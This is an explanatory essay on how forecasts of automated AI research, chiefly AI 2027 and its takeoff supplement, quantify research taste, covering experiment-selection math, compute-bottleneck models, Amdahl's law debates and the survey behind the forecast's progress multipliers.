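# Research taste as the driver of AI-automated research progress

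## What is research taste, and why do forecasts of automated AI research depend on it?

Research taste, a common phrase among scientists, is a researcher's skill at choosing what to work on and which experiments to run, and at drawing correct conclusions from the results. Several forecasts of automated AI research treat taste as a quantity. In these forecasts, AI systems will one day have more of it than any human, and this will multiply the progress a laboratory makes with the computers it already owns.

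In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, one of the most detailed of these forecasts. The scenario describes a company that hands more and more of its AI research to its own AI systems, so that better AI speeds up the work that produces better AI. How fast this loop could run depends on what AI research consists of and which parts delay the rest.

### One cycle of AI research

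Much of the work of improving AI models consists of running experiments. *When Decades Become Days*, an essay that analyzes the AI 2027 scenario for general readers, describes an experiment as training a new model with some change to the training process and checking whether the change helped. Researchers have plenty of ideas for changes, but they cannot reliably predict which ones will work, and every test takes engineering time and hours on expensive chips.

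Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn faster if it saw easy texts before hard ones. To test this, she has to decide how to rank texts by difficulty, how large a model to train, what to compare it with, and what result would change her mind. She then writes code to sort the data, start the training run and record the scores. The run occupies a set of processors for hours or days, and somebody should watch it in case it crashes. The result is two curves, one slightly below the other. She has to judge whether the gap is real, whether it comes from the ordering or from some side effect of the sorting, and whether it would persist in a model a thousand times larger. She uses her answers to decide what to try next, which may mean dropping the idea.

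Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, the technical supplement to the scenario, divide this work in two. *Experiment selection* means thinking up and prioritising experiments and interpreting their results. *Experiment implementation* means coding, running and monitoring an experiment already chosen. In the example, the original hunch, the reading of the two curves and the choice of what to do next are selection, while the code and the run are implementation. Writers disagree about where experiment design belongs. The scenario text counts it as engineering, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, a test of AI systems' research judgment, count it as taste. The second usage seems more sensible because deciding what to compare is mostly judgment, and because it fits a definition of taste based on how much a researcher learns.

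For *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers. They described moving back and forth between the steps of this cycle, because a bug or an odd number in the middle of one experiment sets off a smaller cycle of guessing and testing. Six stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, although these seem to take little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and slow. Counting working hours would therefore understate the importance of taste, because a poor choice of topic can waste months of excellent engineering.

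One of Owen's interviewees doubted that choosing experiments can be separated from implementing them. This researcher argued that in novel work, writing the code yourself and noticing each decision along the way is part of how you come to understand the result. If that is right, a laboratory that hands all its coding to AI may weaken the judgment of the people still choosing the experiments, an effect that is missed when selection and implementation are treated as separate.

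Taste is also needed at points where a simple diagram of the research cycle would not show it. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks done at a leading AI company, and the list is meant to divide the work more finely where it calls for taste. One example is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from bulk data. Someone has to make that spending decision using evidence from smaller runs.

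### Strategic and tactical taste

In *My Research Process*, Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, defines research taste broadly as the intuitions and judgments that guide a researcher through any open-ended decision, including which finding to put at the centre of a write-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it more narrowly as "basically how fast you learn from experiments". Forecasts need the narrow definition because it is the only one of the two that can be converted into a rate of progress.

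Nanda's more useful contribution is to distinguish two kinds of taste by how quickly feedback arrives. *Strategic taste* is skill at choosing a research problem or a major direction, where feedback may take months or years. *Tactical taste* is skill at attacking the chosen problem, such as designing an experiment or interpreting a plot, where feedback often comes within minutes or days. The researcher in the example used strategic taste when she decided to work on the order of the data rather than, for example, the structure of the network. She used tactical taste when she picked a model size and a comparison.

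He thinks people mostly learn taste, though talent plays an important role, and that they learn strategic taste slowly because they see so few completed examples over a career. AI systems may face a similar difficulty. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine training them on tasks such as picking the most promising research breakthroughs of the past six months, but concede that reliable answers to train against would be hard to get. They also point out that many coding tasks have this problem, so a solution for coding might, with some tinkering, also work for research.

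Jaffe and Sherburn test only tactical taste. They fix the research problem beforehand and measure how well a model designs and interprets experiments, using computing time as the unit. If a human expert needs 20 hours on a GPU (the kind of processor on which AI models train) to reach a certain score, and a model reaches it in 10, they count the model as having twice the expert's experimental taste. A model could do very well on such a test and still be poor at deciding which problems a laboratory should work on.

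### Compute, algorithms and the progress multiplier

AI companies use their computing power, or "compute", to train their main models, serve their users and try out ideas. The compute used to try out ideas is called *experiment compute*. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's sketch of a typical month, one large training run uses most of a project's compute and several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with tiny runs in between to find bugs. Ideas that look good at small scale get a larger test, and a few eventually go into the main run. At each step, someone decides which ideas to test further.

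AI systems improve because companies use more compute or use it more efficiently. *Algorithmic progress* means getting more capability from the same compute, or the same capability from less. AI 2027 attributes about half of current progress to it. Forecasters often combine the two sources into *effective compute*, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A company that doubles its physical training compute and also finds methods that need half as much compute to reach the same capability has quadrupled its effective compute.

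The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster algorithmic progress goes with AI help than without it. If a company with AI help does in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half, its multiplier is 1.5. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish.

Suppose human researchers working alone would halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability every year. With a multiplier of 4, that compute halves every three months, so after a year it is a sixteenth of the original rather than half. Overall AI progress speeds up by less than fourfold. If hardware growth normally supplies half of progress and continues at its old pace, total progress is (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5 times as fast. The multiplier also doesn't raise the limit on possible improvements, so those that human researchers would have exhausted in ten years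 run out in two and a half.

### The AI 2027 milestones

The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record. The year in the title was their most likely date at the time of publication, and their median estimates were somewhat later. Their revised model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did. Research taste is important because of the order of events rather than their dates.

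A *superhuman coder* is an AI system that does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best engineer and 30 times as fast. Using 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers. The definition doesn't cover thinking up experiments or setting priorities. A *superhuman AI researcher* does the whole job of the best human researcher, including the parts that require taste, with the same advantages in speed and number.

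Kokotajlo and Lifland set a higher bar for a *superintelligent AI researcher*. On a logarithmic scale, its lead over the best human researcher must be twice that researcher's lead over the company's median researcher. Doubling a gap on that scale squares the ratio, so if the best researcher is 3 times as good as the median, this AI is 9 times as good as the best. The last milestone, *artificial superintelligence*, has a lead of that kind in every cognitive task.

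Kokotajlo and Lifland expect coding to be automated first, because examples of code are abundant and it is easier to check whether a program works than whether an experiment was worth running. In the AI 2027 scenario, the AI of January 2027 is nearly as good as the top human experts at research engineering, but its research taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile scientist at the company. People still choose the experiments that AI systems carry out.

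Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superhuman coders would make the coding part of research about a hundred times faster, but overall algorithmic progress only about five times faster. Experiments would still need hours on the chips, and somebody would still have to interpret each result before designing the next test. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that without better experiment selection, scarce hardware and waiting time would bring "sharply diminishing returns", with each further improvement in coding adding less progress than the one before. Better research taste means choosing experiments that each contribute more, so it can keep speeding up progress when the number of experiments can no longer grow much.

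The AI researchers interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* also thought that experiment compute would probably be a bottleneck, and that abundant AI labour could get significantly more insight from that compute by designing experiments and choosing projects better. But they named other ways around the bottleneck that have little to do with taste, such as running smaller experiments or favouring improvements that don't need large ones.

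*When Decades Become Days* gives a rough idea of how much taste might contribute to a research speedup. In its scenario, research eventually runs about 2,500 times as fast as it would without AI. One way to reach that figure is to choose experiments that are 10 times better, learn 5 times as much from each one, eliminate the bugs that waste half of all experiments, and use 25 times less compute per experiment. Taste supplies the first two factors, which multiply to 50, and the other two also multiply to 50. The numbers are illustrative, and the essay, which is sceptical of the timetable, says that any one of these steps would be a remarkable achievement.

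### Four claims in one

The forecast that superhuman taste will drive AI progress joins together four claims, and each could be true or false without settling the others.

1. Taste multiplies compute. A researcher with twice the taste gets as much from a given amount of experiment compute as another would get from double the amount. Jaffe and Sherburn define taste so that this holds within a single task; whether it holds for a whole laboratory's progress is a question of fact.
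2. Human researchers differ greatly in taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe that there is a substantial gap even between the median and the best employee of a leading AI company. Researchers' results also differ for other reasons, among them luck, colleagues and access to compute.
3. AI systems can exceed the best human researchers in taste, strategic as well as tactical.
4. The gain continues well beyond the best humans. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign of returns levelling off at the top of the human range and infer a great deal of room above it, though they call their reasoning about where the ceiling lies highly speculative.

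AI systems might overtake every human researcher but stop improving just above that level, in which case the third claim would be true and the fourth false. Or researchers might differ enormously in taste for reasons that no training method can reproduce. AI could surpass humans whether or not humans differ much among themselves, but forecasters still need the second claim because nobody has yet observed a vastly superhuman researcher. They use the spread among people to estimate the value of greater skill. If the best researcher had only 1.2 times the taste of the median, a superintelligent AI researcher would have just 1.44 times the taste of the best human, under the same definition that produced the factor of 9 above.

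## How does better choice of experiments get more progress from the same compute?

A laboratory gains more from choosing its experiments better when the candidates differ widely in value and when it can predict which are more valuable before seeing the results.

### Choosing the best of T candidates

In early 2024 Eli Lifland wrote a simulation of a laboratory repeatedly making this choice. His outline of the program, *Pseudocode for the model*, begins with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each experiment has a value, the factor by which it would improve the efficiency of the laboratory's algorithms, and separate durations, in weeks, for designing, programming, running and analysing it. The program draws these numbers from lognormal distributions, in which most numbers are modest and a few are very large. Ten teams then work through the pool.

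In this simulation, taste is a single number, T. When a team needs a new experiment, the program picks T candidates at random, and the team runs the one that offers the most value per week of its own work. Raising T from 1 to 100 lets a team run the best of 100 random candidates instead of a single random one.

In a simplified case where every experiment uses the same amount of compute and the team can predict each one's value perfectly, the gain from taste is the expected value of the best of T candidates divided by the value of an average candidate. For a given T, this ratio depends only on the shape of the distribution of candidates' values.

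If values lie evenly between 0 and 1 (a uniform distribution), the average is 1/2 and the best of T candidates has an expected value of T/(T + 1). For 100 candidates that is 0.99, about twice the average. Even perfect taste could not do better than twice the average, because no candidate is worth more than 1.

If the values of experiments follow an exponential distribution, the number of experiments that reach a given value falls by the same proportion with each added unit of value. The expected value of the best of T experiments is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T times the average, or about 5.2 times the average for 100 experiments.

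A Pareto distribution has a heavier tail. With an exponent of 2, doubling any threshold for an experiment's value leaves a quarter as many experiments above it. The value of the best of T experiments grows roughly with the square root of T, and the best of 100 is worth 8.9 times the average experiment.

| Candidates (T) | Uniform | Exponential | Pareto, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
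| 10 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 28 |

The exponential and Pareto columns are almost the same for ten candidates and separate only when there are many more. To double what it gets from 100 candidates, a team would need about 400 in the Pareto case and about 18,000 in the exponential case. So you learn little about what a much more thorough search could achieve from watching people choose among a handful of ideas. For the lognormal distributions that Lifland used, the gain depends on their width. If the natural logarithm of value has a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 candidates is worth 8.2 times the average.

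The simulation takes two shortcuts that affect what "taste" means in it. Its teams rank experiments by value per week of human work and ignore how long the chips will be busy, which Lifland notes is not ideal. For example, one experiment might improve efficiency by 4% and use 1,000 GPU-hours, while another improves it by 2% and uses 100. If both take a researcher two weeks, the simulated team picks the first, although the second gives five times as much improvement per GPU-hour. This ranking is wrong once AI systems do the coding and chips are the scarce input.

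The simulation's other shortcut is its fixed pool of 10,000 experiments. If no experiment runs twice, a team with excellent taste and a team with none would eventually run the same experiments, just in a different order. Better taste brings progress sooner but doesn't change the total, unless better researchers also think of experiments that others would never have put in the pool. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that they never found time to explore the simulation in detail, so it is better to treat it as a clear statement of the idea than as evidence for it.

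### When researchers cannot foresee the value

Perfect foresight is an odd assumption, because anyone who had it wouldn't need to run the experiment. Real researchers choose experiments by forecasting how well each will turn out, and they have often overrated the one with the best forecast.

For the lognormal pool, we can calculate how much imperfect forecasts reduce the gain. Let *r* be the correlation between the logarithms of the candidates' true and predicted values, and assume that the errors in the logarithms are normally distributed. Choosing by these forecasts then brings the same expected gain as choosing perfectly from a pool whose log values have *r* times the standard deviation. With 100 candidates and a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, the expected gain falls from 8.2 with perfect forecasts to 3.2 when *r* is 0.5, and to 2.0 when *r* is 0.3.

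Generating more candidates does little to make up for imperfect forecasts. At *r* = 0.5, a team would have to rank more than 100,000 candidates to match what a perfect forecaster gets from 100. An AI system that produced a huge number of ideas but ranked them no better than people do would therefore add much less than its output suggests.

Two of the five laboratory researchers in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* had different views on these quantities. One thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, as in a Pareto distribution, so abundant AI labour might draw more of its experiments from the top end. Another thought that noise in experimental data limits how well anyone can choose experiments, and that many people already choose very well. Both could be right, because a pool of experiments can have a very long tail that nobody can see in advance.

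In March 2024, the interviewers asked each researcher to imagine that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, had replaced each employee, and then asked how much several improvements would help. In the table below, the figures in the two columns on experiments apply to the experimental part of a project, while those for prioritisation apply to the whole project.

| Researcher | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better-prioritised resources | Overall AI progress |
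|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% faster | 5% faster | 20% faster | 10 years' worth in 4 to 5 |
| 2 | Less than removing all bugs (1.5x to 2x) | More than removing all bugs | About the same as removing all bugs | 5 years' worth in 1.5 |
| 3 | 2x to 4x | 10x | 10x to 100x | 60 years' worth in 3 |
| 4 | 2x to 5x | A massive speedup | Little effect | 10 years' worth in 3 to 4 |
| 5 | 10% to 15% faster | 15% to 20% faster | 5% faster | 10 years' worth in 1 to 2 |

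These people had done the job themselves, yet their estimates of the gain from better experiment design differed severalfold. Individual researchers' answers weren't always consistent either. Researcher 5's three factors and a 5% gain from eliminating bugs multiply to about 1.5, but the same person expected overall progress to be five to ten times as fast. Either most of the gain would come from other sources or the numbers are loose guesses.

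In the scenario, the copies also had exactly the same skills as the employees they replaced. The answers therefore address how 900 times as much thinking would affect the choice of experiments. They leave out the effect of better judgment, which a superhuman AI researcher would presumably also have.

### How much does research slow down with less compute?

Kokotajlo and Lifland ran two informal polls to find out how strongly compute limits research. In a Slack group, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast their research would go with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 0.6 times the current speed, with answers ranging from 0.2 to 1. With ten times the compute, their median was 1.18 times the current speed. On Twitter, 185 people answered the question about ten times the compute, and the median was between 1.2 and 2, closer to 2.

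Kokotajlo and Lifland suspected that the Slack group used less compute than researchers at the leading companies do, so they lowered 0.6 to 0.4. They then guessed that with a thirtieth of the compute, research would run at 22% of its current speed. If a company's staff all worked 30 times as fast on unchanged hardware, each person would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own working time, so they estimated that research would progress about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22). Had they kept the original 0.6 and extrapolated at a constant rate, the answer would have been 14, so their judgment about six people's answers roughly halved the estimate.

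If taste multiplies compute, the polls also imply that research speed rises much less than proportionally with taste. Respondents thought that ten times the compute would make them at most about twice as fast, so tenfold better taste should help about as much. In the sped-up company, thirtyfold better taste would make up for the missing compute and raise the multiplier from 7 to 30, a little over fourfold.

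The respondents were presumably imagining more chips but the same number of working hours in which to plan runs, write code and read results. Extra compute is less useful to someone who has no time to use it. If AI systems supplied those hours, extra compute would be more valuable, and so would the research taste that gets more progress from it.

### A ceiling, and how taste might raise it

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that partly replace each other, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, applies it to AI research:

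$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here *Y* is the pace of algorithmic progress, *K* is compute, *L* is research labour (human or AI), and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Many papers instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is above 0 (σ above 1), the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When ρ is below 0 (σ below 1), they are complements, and even unlimited labour cannot raise the pace of progress above α^(1/ρ) times *K*.

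If α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5, and today's compute, labour and pace of progress are all set to 1, the ceiling on the pace is 4. A hundred times as much labour raises the pace to 3.3, and adding even more can raise it by at most another 0.7.

The effect of a tenfold improvement in taste depends on where taste enters the formula. If an hour of work by a researcher with good taste is worth several hours of an ordinary colleague's, taste multiplies *L*. If she instead learns from one run what the colleague learns from ten, it multiplies *K*.

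| | Today's labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's taste | 1.0 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Tenfold taste, multiplying labour | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Tenfold taste, multiplying compute | 2.3 | 23 | 40 |

With today's labour, it makes no difference whether better taste improves only labour or multiplies compute. With a hundred times the labour, taste that only improves labour raises progress by 14%, while taste that multiplies compute raises it sevenfold and lifts the ceiling by the full factor of ten. So the poll respondents could be right that extra compute would help only a little today, and Kokotajlo and Lifland could still be right that better taste would help a lot later.

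The best-of-T model suggests that taste mostly augments compute, since it adds value to each experiment that the chips run. But thinking up and comparing candidate experiments takes labour. A company with abundant AI labour could consider a thousand candidates for each experiment it runs, instead of ten, and so use labour in place of more compute. How much compute this can replace depends on how the values of experiments are distributed. If they are uniformly distributed, better selection can at most double the yield of an average experiment. If they follow a Pareto distribution and researchers can foresee them, the gain has no ceiling. Whether compute and labour are complements may therefore depend on how much better the best experiments are than the rest.

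### Are compute and labour complements?

Sceptics of rapid automated progress often take their values of ρ from other industries. Forethought's note describes a version of this argument from Epoch AI, which used an estimate of σ = 0.7 for American manufacturing. With equal weights, that puts the ceiling at about six times the present pace. Davidson reports economy-wide estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to ceilings between about 2 and 100 times the present pace.

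Two of his many reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research bear on taste. First, the economic estimates come from places where the number of workers per machine changed, so they don't show what happens when workers become smarter. Second, the ratio of labour to capital in the data varied by a factor of about two, and forecasters want to extrapolate to factors of thousands. Both points seem right to methodological sceptics and enthusiasts, but they are reasons to distrust the borrowed numbers, not to believe a particular higher one.

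Davidson bases his own range for ρ, −0.2 to 0, on a judgment that ceilings below 10 are implausible and ceilings below 30 are somewhat implausible, given that abundant AI labour could, among other things, have much better ideas and design much better experiments. His ρ therefore already includes some of the benefit of taste, and a forecaster who takes ρ from this note and then multiplies compute by a taste factor would count that part twice. Davidson is tentative, and puts the chance that software alone could raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10% to 40%.

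Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on AI companies. Their data cover 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024 from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Compute and research labor are substitutes if the companies responded by buying a lot more compute per employee, and complements if they kept the mix roughly the same. A regression of compute per employee on the ratio of wages to compute prices gives σ directly.

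In the baseline version σ is 2.58, so compute and labour are strong substitutes. But training runs grew enormously over the same decade, and perhaps an experiment is only informative if it is reasonably close in size to the models a company is about to train. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, measured as its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ was then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

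The two results are far apart, and the data can't settle which version is right. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and that the second estimate could be badly wrong because of it. It also means that once the regression controls for training compute, headcount is the only thing left for prices to explain. For both reasons, the second estimate deserves little weight.

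The baseline estimate is also less certain than it looks. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, which would make compute and research labor complements rather than substitutes, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar. The change might not matter for a long time, because with equal weights on the two inputs, σ = 0.89 still allows progress to reach about 300 times today's pace before it hits the ceiling.

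Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as being of one quality, so they don't measure taste. But the second version of their model could represent it through a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. A researcher who can learn what she needs from runs a thousandth the size of frontier runs can do a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu hold this factor fixed. If AI systems were better than people at judging which small-scale results will carry over to larger scales, the factor would rise and the supply of useful experiments would grow with no new chips.

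The evidence is mixed on how much better choice of experiments could speed up progress. Forethought points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. That is hard to explain if such experiments are the bottleneck. On the other hand, Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that his team at the University of Chicago's XLab found that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. One of the interviewed laboratory researchers gave the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2. Even a researcher with excellent taste couldn't see that effect in a small model that doesn't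 have it, though taste might help her pick the smallest model that does.

Later work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experiment compute as a possible bottleneck if it strongly complements AI capabilities, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explicitly leaves this bottleneck out of its model. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the data and assumptions are less reliable than most people realise and that experiments are now the best way to improve on them.

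### Amdahl's law

A related objection comes from Amdahl's law in computer engineering. If a share *p* of a job goes *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. So if a tenth of AI research can't go any faster, research as a whole can never go more than ten times as fast. Amdahl's law is the CES formula with ρ = −1 and the part that doesn't speed up in place of compute.

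Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the law doesn't apply to better choices. They imagine an AI system that is superb at choosing experiments but worse than people at carrying them out. Even if implementation takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster, progress could more than double, because the experiments are better. More generally, they claim that choosing experiments *N* times as valuable multiplies progress by *N*, whatever happens in the rest of the process.

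Suppose each experiment takes ten weeks, with two for choosing and interpreting it, four for coding and four for running it on the chips, and each improves efficiency by 1%. An AI that did the choosing and interpreting instantly, but no better, would save two weeks and make progress 1.25 times as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts. An AI that took the full two weeks but found experiments worth 4% each would make progress about four times as fast, even though no step would be quicker. Amdahl's law doesn't cover this second gain because it assumes a fixed list of tasks, and better taste changes which experiments are run.

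The claim about *N* also assumes that the better experiments need no more compute. If the 4% experiments each need twice as much and chips are the constraint, the gain is twofold, and Josephson's finding suggests that more valuable experiments do tend to need more compute. The claim further assumes that no other work limits progress. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critical essay on the forecast, argues that AI research includes many activities besides the experimental cycle, such as collecting data and designing evaluations, and that overall progress isn't simply the product of progress in each. A delay in this other work does little harm if the work merely adds to progress. But if better algorithms are useless without it, and it takes up a fifth of the effort and can't speed up, even perfect taste can't make progress more than five times as fast.

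In the discussion below the essay, its writer gave a numerical example of this. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI gives little help with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition at least as good as people at any activity that would otherwise be a bottleneck, and runs 30 times as fast. Even if it only matches a person's ability at those ten activities, it does them 30 times as fast, which raises the limit on progress to 3,000 times. He concluded that any argument against very large speedups has to be based on compute.

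The writer largely accepted this. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, he withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, and said he might instead expect the milestones to take longer to reach because they are so demanding. He still found the multipliers hard to believe and doubted, among other things, whether superhuman taste could get dramatically more out of each experiment. Greenblatt guessed, by extrapolating from the gap between median and top employees, that much better taste and flawless implementation together could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful.

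## How have forecasters put numbers on research taste?

Forecasters have no direct measurements of how much research taste a company's best scientist has, so they have asked such scientists' colleagues to guess. For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight of these colleagues and used their answers in calculating every progress multiplier in the forecast above the one for coding.

### A survey of eight researchers and engineers

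Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best person than if everyone were as good as its median person, with the same compute in both cases. The median answer was 6.25 times. For research taste alone, excluding engineering, it was 3.25 times.

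Dividing 6.25 by 3.25 leaves a factor of about 1.9 for engineering and everything else. This is only a rough estimate because the medians come from separate answers, but the respondents apparently thought that taste accounts for most of the gap.

The median of eight answers is the average of the middle two, so asking one or two other friends could have changed it a lot. Friends of people who forecast an intelligence explosion may also be unusually impressed by talent. But Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before seeing any answers, so the respondents weren't just repeating the forecasters' number.

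Nobody has seen a company of either kind, so a respondent has to imagine several hundred people who are all as good as the best one, then estimate how much they would get in each other's way when chips and good projects are limited. Someone might know that a colleague picks better experiments and still have no idea what a company of such colleagues would achieve.

### How the answers became a 25-fold speedup

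Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the progress multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher, with its 30-fold advantages in speed and number, in three ways.

One estimate starts with today's company. Kokotajlo and Lifland used their compute polls to estimate that the company would get a 7-fold speedup if its staff worked 30 times as fast. They estimated that having 30 times as many workers would multiply that speedup by another factor of 3, with a range of 1.5 to 6. They got this factor by brainstorming what extra workers could do when chips are scarce, such as watching each run and stopping it once the next experiment looks more valuable.

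Kokotajlo and Lifland use the survey when they raise everyone to the level of the best researcher. The full 6.25 would be too much because a real company already employs some of its best people. They assumed that going from the real mix of staff to an all-best company captures half of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

Finally, they made a reduction for lost diversity. AI researchers would mostly be copies of each other and would share blind spots that a varied group of people would not. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that this multiplies research speed by something between about a quarter and 0.95. Taking the middle of that range as roughly a half, the calculation is:

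$$7 \times 3 \times 2.5 \times 0.5 \approx 26$$

Their 90% interval runs from 8 to 139. Lifland would have raised one input from 7 to about 10 because AI systems don't need to sleep, but Kokotajlo preferred to keep it at 7.

Another estimate starts from the interviews in which five laboratory researchers imagined 30 fast copies of every employee. The geometric mean of their forecasts for overall AI progress is about 5 times the current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because about half of current progress comes from growth in training compute, which the copies would not speed up. They then multiplied by the same 2.5 for competence and got 24.

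They were surprised that the two methods gave such similar answers, and settled on 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since both methods take the 2.5 from the same eight people. The calculation from the interviews also isn't reduced for lost diversity, although the AI workforce would be just as uniform. Halving it for the same reason would give about 12.

For the remaining estimate, a bottom-up breakdown, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the factor of 5 for superhuman coders by seven others, including factors for running smaller experiments and stopping failed ones earlier. Two of the factors cover taste, one of 2 to 8 for the quantity of AI researchers and one of 1.5 to 5 for their quality. The result was 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900. They wrote that this "feels too high" and set it aside.

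They were probably right to distrust it, though a feeling is a weak reason. The middles of the two taste ranges multiply to about 11, so without any gain in taste the total would still be close to 40. The breakdown probably counts some benefits more than once. The five interviewed researchers had a similar problem. Their separate factors multiplied to an average of 14, but they gave 5 when asked directly.

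But the multiplier of 5 for superhuman coders comes from the same kind of breakdown. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged that the implausible result for AI researchers is a reason to lower the coder multiplier. They also saw reasons to raise it, and rounded 5.8 down to 5.

### From 25 to 250 and 2,000

Kokotajlo and Lifland derived the multiplier for a superintelligent AI researcher from its definition, which amounts to squaring the gap between the median and the best human researcher. They used 3.25 for this gap rather than 6.25 because they expected engineering to matter much less once AI systems do all of it. This gave 25 × 3.25², or 264, which they rounded to 250.

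Because the gap in taste is squared, the multiplier is sensitive to the survey result. A true gap of 2 would give a multiplier of 100, and a gap of 5 would give 625. Both gaps are easily within the error of eight informal guesses.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that going from a superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence takes another 1.25 jumps, each as large as the jump from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. They attributed a bit less than one jump to outdoing the best person in the whole field instead of in one company, and about half a jump to mastering every other cognitive task. One jump multiplies progress by about 10, so 1.25 jumps would multiply it by about 18. They reduced this to 8 because they expected diminishing returns to research, but they didn't calculate the size of that effect. Multiplying the superintelligent AI researcher's 250 by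 8 gives 2,000 for artificial superintelligence.

The forecast uses these multipliers to turn human research time into calendar time. For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how long human researchers would need without AI help or extra chips.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Forecast time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, if the AI isn't already a superhuman researcher | 0.3 years |
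| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

At a constant 25 times human speed, 19 years of research would take nine months, and at 250 times it would take four weeks. In the simulation, the multiplier rises as the research progresses, and the work takes a little under four months.

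With a taste gap of 2 instead of 3.25, the same step would take about five months. So although the survey answer is shaky, it affects the result less than the 19-year estimate, which has an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said the human-only times were rougher estimates than the multipliers. He thought the method's biggest weakness was that it is hard to know how to ask anyone about those times.

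### A scale of standard deviations

In December 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced this series of milestones with the AI Futures Model, a simulation in which coding ability and research taste each improve continuously. Lifland told AXRP that, in the model, even infinite coding labour would speed up software research by a factor of only about 15, so very fast progress would have to come mostly from better taste.

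Other forecasters don't put a number on taste. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, treats taste and software engineering as a single skill. One critic of the AI Futures Model has suggested that they may be two ends of a spectrum from small tasks to large ones. METR's model addresses when AI takes over research, and METR acknowledges that the simplification could lead it to underestimate progress after that if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

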